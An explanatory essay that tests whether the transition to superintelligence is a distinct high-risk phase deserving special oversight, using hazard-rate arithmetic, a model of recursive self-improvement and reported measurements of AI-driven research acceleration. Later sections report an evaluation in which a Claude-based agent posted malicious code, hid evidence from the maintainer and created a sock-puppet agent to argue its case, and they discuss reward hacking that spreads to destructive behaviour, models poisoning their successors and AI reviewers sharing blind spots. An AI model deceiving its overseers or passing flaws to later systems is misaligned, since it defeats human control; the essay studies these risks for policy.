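# Whether the transition to superintelligence is a distinct high-risk phase that warrants special oversight

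## What the claim says and how to measure it

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It remains hypothetical, but AI companies are trying to build it. Some researchers, company leaders and legislators hold that most of the catastrophic risk from AI falls in the transition, a bounded period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that governments should therefore concentrate oversight and enforcement on that period. Others reply that the period has no clear start or end, or that weaker systems before it and the world after it are just as dangerous.

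Three Oxford researchers, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, made an early academic version of the claim in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018). They assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century and asked what sort of policy would suit it. They wrote that the transition "will pose substantial, even existential, risks". In a footnote, they added that some people might prefer to delay superintelligence until they are close to death, because its arrival "might involve a momentarily elevated level of risk". The word "momentarily" implies that the risk would rise and then fall, as the case for special oversight requires. They mention this as a possibility but do not argue for it.

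People who single out superintelligence today do not all place the danger in the transition. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that its researchers think people cannot prevent the technology but can slow it down until the world is ready. That view places much of the danger in the transition, since a prepared world would avoid that danger. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban, which fits more naturally with the view that superintelligence itself is the problem.

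Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, seems to worry about both the transition to superintelligence and what comes after it. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes him as finding it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, which then do the same. He finds it equally hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Runaway self-improvement is a danger of the transition, but a superintelligence that nobody can control stays dangerous for as long as it exists.

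### Five premises

The claim needs all of the following:

1. The transition has edges, a beginning and an end that set it apart from the years around it.
2. The risk of catastrophe per year peaks between those edges.
3. Once superintelligence is established, the risk falls and stays low.
4. People can recognise the beginning in time to act on it.
5. Oversight does more good in the transition than the same effort would do before or after it.

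The first three are about the world and the last two are about policy. The two groups are easy to confuse because high risk during the transition is often a reason for special oversight (rules, inspection or enforcement that apply only to the transition and are stricter than those for other AI), but it does not settle the matter. If the risk spikes during the transition, but the spike begins inside one company's data centre and nobody outside learns of it for a year, special oversight would start too late to help. Or the risk might be spread evenly over fifty years, but for five of those years only a handful of companies can build dangerous systems. Inspectors might then get most of their results in those five years, even though the risk never peaks.

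Bostrom and colleagues offer a way to state the policy half of the claim that does not depend on how much regulation someone favours in general. Let X be the weight a person now gives to some objective, such as economic equality, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The person should then give the objective a weight of f_Y(X), where f is a fairly simple function. In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount to X. For oversight, a libertarian and an enthusiast for regulation start from very different values of X, but both could accept that the circumstances call for more oversight than they would otherwise want. The method works only if f behaves similarly across many starting points. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if every ideology needed its own answer, f would be only a lookup table.

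The argument's circumstances Y also extend beyond the transition. One is the possible discovery of a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once somebody has invented it. Such a device would still be cheap a century later. So if the argument succeeds, it supports special policy for a world with superintelligence. Whether that policy could lapse when the transition ends depends on whether the risk falls.

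### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". This excludes a program that beats everyone only at chess or mathematics, and also one that merely equals the best specialist in every field. Looser definitions are common. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that superintelligence surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field, but he did not specify a large margin. Under that definition, the transition would end sooner than under Bostrom's.

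US federal documents now use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September 2026, the day he also announced a voluntary safety accord with AI companies, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported. The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) explains that the technology and the legal definition stay the same, so SI is whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system, such as a program that recommends films, that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions,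 recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments.

In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out that statutes, state laws and contracts will keep using "AI", so organisations must handle two vocabularies that may not always refer to the same systems. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term. Usage is already uneven. Giella found a State Department page that describes an initiative as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for frontier models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it, which would bring the term back near Bostrom's meaning. The administration's Super Intelligence Task Force has issued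 guidance on AI compliance. Readers of American documents should therefore check what the phrase covers before counting a rule or a body as oversight of superintelligence.

The transition begins when AI can do most AI research itself. This may happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. A system might be able to do most AI research while still being worse than people at teaching a child or negotiating a contract. AI research matters more than those other skills because it makes recursive self-improvement possible. If recursive self-improvement makes AI capability grow very fast, that growth is called an intelligence explosion. Bostrom and colleagues picture early versions of superintelligence quickly building more advanced ones, with economic growth rates rising by perhaps several orders of magnitude.

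The transition ends when superintelligence is established, but "established" could mean different things. It could mean that one laboratory has a single superintelligent system, which its developers could still switch off, or that thousands of such systems run most of the economy. Years could separate the two. People who agree about every danger may still disagree about how much of the danger falls within the transition, because they place its end at different points.

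The definition of catastrophe also matters. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari's review of a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives as examples human extinction and a global collapse of civilisation from which people cannot recover. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but not an existential one if societies rebuilt afterwards. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

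Many dangers could count toward the risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, covers several, including takeover by AI, takeover by the people who control superintelligence, and new destructive technologies such as bioweapons and drone swarms. The risk will probably look more concentrated around the transition if only takeover by AI is counted, since weapons can spread and tyrannies can form at many other times.

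The last term, the hazard rate, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the rate is h in every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. This is close to h multiplied by n for small rates over short periods, but well below it for large rates or long periods. Insurers estimate the hazard rate for house fires from records of past fires. There are no such records for existential catastrophe, so every estimate of its rate is a judgement.

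### Step risk and state risk

Chapter 14 of Bostrom's book divides risks into state risks and step risks, according to how they depend on time. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Bostrom with the distinction, though it notes a few earlier mentions. State risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroids are the standard example. Unless people learn to deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from a transition between conditions. It arises only when the transition begins, and the total does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

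A state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over a century and about 18% over two centuries. A step risk of 10% is close to the one-century total, but people face it only once, whether they take the step in 2030 or in 2130. They therefore have reason to leave a dangerous state early, but they gain nothing by delaying a dangerous step unless they use the time to make it safer. The EA Forum entry says that there is no presumption for or against delaying step risks, and that the right course depends on the particular risk.

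Ord takes up the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), using "transition risk" for what Bostrom calls "step risk". Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about the book, described state risks as those that societies must meet as fast as possible and transition risks as those they must manage as sustainably as possible. Fitch's description emphasises patience more than the distinction itself does. Ord's term is also easier to misread than Bostrom's, because risk during the transition to superintelligence is not automatically transition risk in Ord's sense. Some of it might build up month by month, say for as long as a company operates a powerful system that it only partly controls, and that part is state risk.

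The EA Forum entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. That is plausible for a disaster that depends on whether the first superintelligence has acceptable goals, if the outcome settles the matter for good. It is much less plausible for AI that helps people make weapons, since that danger lasts as long as people have the tools. Even the first case assumes that the step happens only once, because a long enough series of steps is hard to distinguish from a state risk. If ten developers each build a superintelligence, and each attempt carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, the combined chance is about 9.6%. With a hundred developers, it is about 63%.

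The same entry contains a broader argument that most existential risk comes from steps. Natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be step risks, and Ord judges human-made risks to be far larger, so most of the total should lie in steps. The weakest premise is that human-made risks tend to be step risks. Nuclear weapons are human-made, yet the danger of nuclear war has lasted for as long as states have kept arsenals, which makes it a state risk. New technology can create a dangerous step, and it can also create a danger that persists afterwards. Any argument about which of these superintelligence would create has to rest on the details of the technology.

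### What "most of the risk" means

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in ten from AI and one in six from all sources, so AI accounts for roughly three fifths of the total. These figures don't show when in the century the danger from AI would fall. A steady risk of 0.1% a year for a hundred years adds up to about 10%, but so does a risk of 2.1% a year for five years with none before or after. The five-year pattern would support the claim that the transition is a distinct high-risk phase, while the steady one would contradict it.

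Testing the claim requires assigning a risk rate to each period. The figures in this table are invented and only illustrate the calculation.

| Period | Length | Hazard per year | Summed hazard | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | 20 years | 0.1% | 2 points | 5% |
| The transition | 5 years | 5% | 25 points | 68% |
| After the transition | 1,000 years | 0.01% | 10 points | 27% |

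With these figures the claim is true, because the five transition years account for about two thirds of the summed hazard over 1,025 years. If the later rate were instead 0.1% a year, the same as before the transition, the thousand years afterwards would contribute 100 points rather than 10, and the transition's share would drop to about 20%. This would happen even though the transition was just as dangerous as before, with a yearly rate still fifty times higher than on either side. The claim that *most* of the risk lies in the transition therefore requires a very low later rate as well as a peak. In this example, the transition accounts for less than half of the total once the later rate passes 0.023% a year. This is why people who make the argument so often believe in a time of perils, a limited period of unusually high existential risk followed by lasting safety.

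A summed hazard of 100 percentage points does not mean that catastrophe is certain, because the sum ignores that a catastrophe in the transition would leave nobody to suffer a later one. Weighting each period's hazard by the chance of surviving until then raises the transition's share to about 71% in the first case and 31% in the second. This correction matters when the rates are high, but the claim still fails in the second case because 31% is well short of most of the risk.

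The transition's share of the total risk can depend as much on two choices unrelated to AI as on the rates. The first is how far ahead to look. If the later rate stays at 0.1% a year but only the first hundred years after the transition are counted, the transition's share returns to 68%. A legislator who thinks in decades and a philosopher who thinks in millennia could therefore accept the same rates and disagree about whether most of the risk lies in the transition. The second choice is when the transition starts and ends. If only two of the five bad years fall inside the official transition, its share in the original table is 27%, because the other three years, which are equally dangerous, are counted outside it.

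Special oversight of the transition can be justified even if the transition holds a low share of the total hazard. A 20% share would still be concentrated in about half a percent of the time, and five years of strict inspection is far easier to organise than a thousand. A high share is not enough to justify special oversight, because the policy choice depends on how much of the risk oversight can remove. If the best available measures would remove a tenth of the hazard in the transition and half of the hazard afterwards, then on the table's figures, oversight during the transition would save 2.5 points and oversight afterwards would save 5, although the transition holds most of the risk. A government with resources for only one of them should choose the longer oversight after the transition.

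The five-year length is also invented, and its effect on the total depends on the kind of risk. If 5% a year is a true state risk, a ten-year transition carries 50 percentage points of risk and a one-year transition carries only 5, so a faster transition is safer. If the 25 points are a step risk, the length makes no difference. People who fear a fast transition tend to believe instead that fitting the same advances into one year would raise the total, because there would be less time to notice and correct mistakes.

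## How AI that builds AI could make the transition short

Whether the transition has a clear start and end depends on the strength of the feedback loop behind recursive self-improvement. If the loop is strong, AI could go from human level to superintelligence within a few years, and those years would stand out from the decades before and after. If it is weak, the change might be so gradual that people would never agree on when it started.

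### The loop and its crossover point

In a simplified version of the loop, copies of a company's current model write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Some experiments yield a better training method, better data or a more efficient algorithm, which the company uses to train its next model. The new model is a better researcher than the old one, and it does the research in the next round. If it also needs less computing power, the company can run more copies of it on the same chips.

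More chips improve AI too, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. The worry about a sudden transition therefore centres on the part of the loop in which AI improves AI software, using chips a company already has. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion".

Bostrom pictures machine intelligence passing human level and then reaching a "crossover", where most of the inputs to its further growth come from the AI itself, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to that part of his book. In his account, a single system later becomes as capable as all of human civilisation, and strong superintelligence comes after that. He calls the passage from human level to superintelligence a slow takeoff if it lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one if it lasts months or years, and a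 fast one if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

The crossover is close to the beginning of the transition as defined earlier, though Bostrom places the crossover after AI reaches human level, and the transition could begin before then.

### How returns to research set the speed

Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. The loop speeds up if AI improves faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't. Eth and Davidson model this with one number, r. Suppose capability A grows as cumulative research input to the power r, and AI supplies that input, so research goes twice as fast whenever A doubles. Each doubling of A then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but AI does that research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long.

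Each doubling of capability takes as long as the one before if r is exactly 1, less time if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the whole endless series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years | no limit |
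| 1 | the same | 5 years | no limit |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 4.3 years | 15 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years | 4.6 years (55 months) |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |

With r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 55 months. That can't happen in practice because there is a limit to how efficient software can get. The model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore includes the distance to that limit. It also accounts for the initial speed-up from automation and for diminishing returns to parallel labour (ten researchers working side by side usually find less than ten times as much as one).

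Growth is explosive only when r exceeds 1, but someone living through the early doublings would hardly notice the difference between r = 1 and a value slightly above it. The first thousandfold gain takes 5 years when r is 1 and 4.3 years when r is 1.05. The table also suggests that Bostrom's fast takeoff would be hard to reach. If the first doubling takes six months, r = 1.2 gives a moderate takeoff. At the same r, the first doubling would have to take six hours for the whole series to fit into 55 hours.

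### What chips, time and people do to the loop

The model so far counts only labour, which AI can supply, as research input, but experiments also need chips. Economists often combine two inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, which here makes the speed of research proportional to labour^a × compute^(1−a). If the two matter equally, a is 0.5, and doubling the labour with a fixed stock of chips makes research only 1.41 times as fast. With r still at 1.2, each doubling of capability then takes 26% longer than the one before, so there is no explosion. An explosion would now require r to exceed 2.

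The loop could also be stronger, because a model twice as capable might do much more than twice as much useful research as it begins to succeed at tasks that earlier models always failed. If labour grows as A^s, the loop accelerates whenever s × a × r is greater than 1. With s = 2, a = 0.5 and r = 1.2, each doubling again takes 11% less time than the one before. People who agree on r can therefore still disagree about whether an explosion will happen, because that also depends on s and a.

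Calendar time is a separate obstacle. If a final training run takes three months, a thousand extra researchers cannot produce a new generation every month unless they learn to get the same results from shorter runs. Work that resists automation has a similar effect, because the slow parts of a process cap its overall speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at the old pace, the whole process goes about nine times faster. Speeding up the automated part further can never make the whole process more than ten times faster.

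These limits can change as the loop runs. When research labour becomes plentiful, chips become the scarce input, which lowers a. Once AI can do the last tenth of the work, the cap of ten disappears. The loop could speed up for a while and then slow down, or the reverse, so an estimate of r from past progress is a weak guide to later doublings.

### What Anthropic reported in June 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives figures on how much of the company's own research AI now does. It reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

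The eightfold rise is a weak proxy for research progress, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. AI also makes it practical to do work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes are useful, but they saved four years of work only if the company would otherwise have had an engineer spend that time on them.

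Coding is also only part of research. If it took up 30% of researchers' time (an invented figure) and became eight times faster, research overall would go only about 1.4 times faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem, since its staff now produce more code than people can comfortably review.

Anthropic's tests of research ability give more direct evidence of whether AI can speed up AI development. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result is not a reason to expect 52-fold gains in real training. Even so, Mythos Preview far exceeded the fourfold speed-up that takes a skilled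 person four to eight hours on the same code.

In another experiment, agents running on Claude worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

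Choosing what to work on is the part of AI research that people still mostly do. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the company had picked moments when the person went wrong, it also tested 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and there the judge preferred the model's idea only about 20% of the time. An AI that runs research alone has to get those moments right too, so the 20% is a better indication than the 64% of how far AI is from doing that.

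### Independent measurements

Outside researchers have found the speed-up hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had been running trials in which developers did some tasks with AI and some without. METR (2026) reported in February that developers were holding back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trials therefore missed the tasks on which AI helps most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how much they get done.

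In May, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. The typical respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR gave reasons to doubt the size of the gain. Anthropic reported a March poll of 130 of its research staff, in which the median answer was a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR asked about the value of work and Anthropic about the quantity, so a worker who uses AI to do many minor extra tasks will report a larger gain in output than in value.

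METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

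The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

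METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. For both reasons, the cause of the acceleration is less well established than the fact that the pace has doubled.

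If AI did cause most of it, research labour must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons that capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If the extra speed comes from algorithms alone, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally (a = 0.5), labour has to grow by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes a still larger increase. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally estimate their own uplift at about twelvefold.

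Even a tenfold boost does not prove that an explosion is coming. A large one-off increase in research labour speeds up progress at first whether r is 0.7 or 1.2, but progress later slows if r is 0.7 and keeps accelerating if it is 1.2. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assesses each link in the loop separately. The link from capability to labour (s above) looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, since a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labour. The link from labour to research (a) looks somewhat stronger. Progress doubled without faster growth in compute, which rules out the view that a shortage of experiments cancels any gain from extra labour, though the shortage could still limit progress later. The link from research back to capability (r) looks only a little stronger. Davidson concludes that an explosion "could go either way", but that full automation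 would make AI progress two to three times faster even without one.

### The case that there is no edge

In the returns model, progress speeds up without a sudden jump. With r = 1.2, the first doubling takes six months and the tenth takes about two, but each step is the same kind of change as the last. Someone who thinks AI progress is continuous can therefore accept the argument so far and still deny that the transition has a beginning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they expect AI's effects to spread over decades.

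The transition could be a distinct phase even if AI capability grows continuously. Countries set an age of majority although people mature gradually, and the rule works because most people well above the line differ from most people well below it. Similarly, a period in which capability doubles every two months differs greatly from one in which it doubles every six, even though the boundary between them is arbitrary.

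Uneven progress is a bigger difficulty. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was far better than a skilled person at speeding up code and, in the same month, far worse at improving on a researcher's good decision. Such a system passes people at one skill after another, so there is no single date on which it reaches human level. The list of skills that count as "most AI research" also changes as AI takes over the easy ones. If people end up spending all their time choosing problems, someone could call that the whole of research and conclude that AI does hardly any of it.

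People may also recognise the beginning of the transition only in hindsight. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* looks back at two measures of AI progress, the length of software tasks that models can complete and the Epoch index. Both show progress speeding up in early 2024, to roughly twice the earlier pace on the index. METR's comparison period at Anthropic starts in March 2024, so the doubling it found comes on top of that earlier one. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

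Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra explains as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version, where it conceded that the true factor might exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

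METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. So even with a numerical threshold and access to private data, informed people disagreed by several months about when Anthropic reached it. An error of that size hardly matters if the transition lasts five years, but if it lasts one year, a large part of it could pass before anyone agreed that it had begun.

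### When it might begin, and whether it has

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Among superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, the median was 2047.

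Leaders of AI companies expect it much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gives a 50% chance that "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, will arrive by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

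Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's definition of AGI is much stricter than Legg's because it requires outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to The Decoder, Legg expects full AGI, which includes exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. Adding those years to 2028 gives 2031 to 2034, which is still well before the expert median, so definitions don't explain the whole gap.

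Recent experience favours the earlier dates. The institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the past 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. A good record over 18 months is a reason to discount the 2050 median, though it doesn't guarantee good forecasts of a milestone years away.

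None of these dates is for the beginning of the transition, which requires only that AI can do most AI research. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple model to estimate that 99% of AI research would be automated around 2032. After METR's November assessment, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on the same kind of extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

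Whether the transition has already begun depends on what "most" refers to. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI accounts for 0.8 out of 2, or about 40% of current progress. That is below Bostrom's crossover, but at METR's upper figure of three times the old pace, the share would be 53%, which is above it. AI's share is higher if we count research labour instead, because a tenfold boost means that AI supplies nine tenths of the effective labour. But "can do most AI research itself" also suggests that AI can work without people steering it, and in June people at Anthropic were still choosing the problems and judging which results to trust. On that reading, the transition had not begun by June. When Anthropic looked at moments when researchers had chosen well, models won about 20% of the time, and that figure would be among the first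 to change if the transition began.

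## Why the risk of catastrophe might peak during the transition

A fast transition could still be safe, so the yearly chance of catastrophe would peak then only if something about the period raised it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set out what that might be. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

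Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which an intelligence explosion would increase the risk from advanced AI. Capability could grow faster than society can steer it or adapt to it. People could lose oversight of AI systems, and then control of them. The checks that keep any one state, company or branch of government from dominating the others could stop working. They don't estimate how likely these outcomes are, but they call the impacts uncertain and say that severe ones are plausible enough to need urgent attention.

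Whether an intelligence explosion is riskier than slower progress is a separate question from whether the transition is riskier than the years before and after it. An explosion can create a peak just by bringing dangers forward. Suppose that AI, at today's pace, would carry 10 percentage points of risk spread evenly over twenty years, or half a point a year. If an explosion squeezed the same advances into two years and changed nothing else, the risk would be 5 points a year, but the total would still be 10. The total goes up only if the speed itself adds risk, as people who fear a fast transition tend to believe.

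### When AI checks AI

People still review much of the work AI does in AI research, but the share they review is shrinking. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

AI could soon produce more research than humans can review. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run if AI matched human experts at today's running costs. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. If the company also had 5,000 human researchers (a figure chosen for illustration), each would have to check 4,000 days' worth of AI work every working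 day, which leaves about seven seconds for each day's worth.

The company would therefore use AI to check AI. This works well if the checkers fail independently. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of flaws will together miss only 1%. If the same training has given both the same blind spots, the second adds nothing and 10% get through. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI systems' safeguards could fail in the same way at the same time, because AI companies use similar training techniques and most systems may come from a handful of base models. He makes this point against the idea that many AI systems would keep each other in check, but it applies equally to AI reviewers.

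People can often check work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who could never find a proof can run a program that verifies every line, and someone who can't write an app can see whether it works. The same applies to any research with a clear score, which includes a lot of AI research, since anyone can time a training run. But no score exists for how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried, so people can't check that as easily.

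Scores also encourage cheating. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to complete a challenge. The agent hid the evidence from the code's maintainer and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. The maintainer was the human check on the agent, but the agent treated that person as another obstacle. Hinton compares people overseeing much more intelligent systems to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

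### Flaws that pass from one system to the next

A model that helps build its successor might write some of the training data, grade the successor's answers or edit the training code. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could use this role to "poison" later systems. It could also pass on a flaw by accident if the successor learns from examples that contain the flaw.

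A small flaw in training can have wide effects on a model's behavior. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in the company's real training environments where cheating was possible. After cheating, the model began to behave destructively in other ways too, as though the cheating had established that it was a bad character. If that model had been training its successor, the successor could have started out with the same problem.

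The loop makes this worse by fitting more generations into each year. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of drifting away from the intended aims, and nobody corrects the drift. With one generation a year, the yearly risk of drift is 2%. With ten, it is 18%, even though the risk per generation hasn't changed.

But developers can also fix one generation's problems in the next. Anthropic now asks Claude to cheat whenever it can during training, because this helps the company find faults in the environments. With this changed instruction, cheating no longer leads to wider bad behaviour. A misaligned model that deliberately tried to pass its aims on to its successor might also fail, because nobody knows a reliable way to give an AI system particular aims.

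That last point does not apply to accidents, which need no skill. Whether flaws accumulate then depends mainly on whether someone notices them. Amodei worries that training is so complicated that it probably contains a vast number of such traps, some of which may become evident only when it is too late. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, but this assumes that those systems are not already flawed.

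### Defences that arrive late

On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appears. At that speed, a law that takes 18 months to draft and pass would take effect after the equivalent of fifteen years of progress at today's pace, and might well regulate systems no longer in use.

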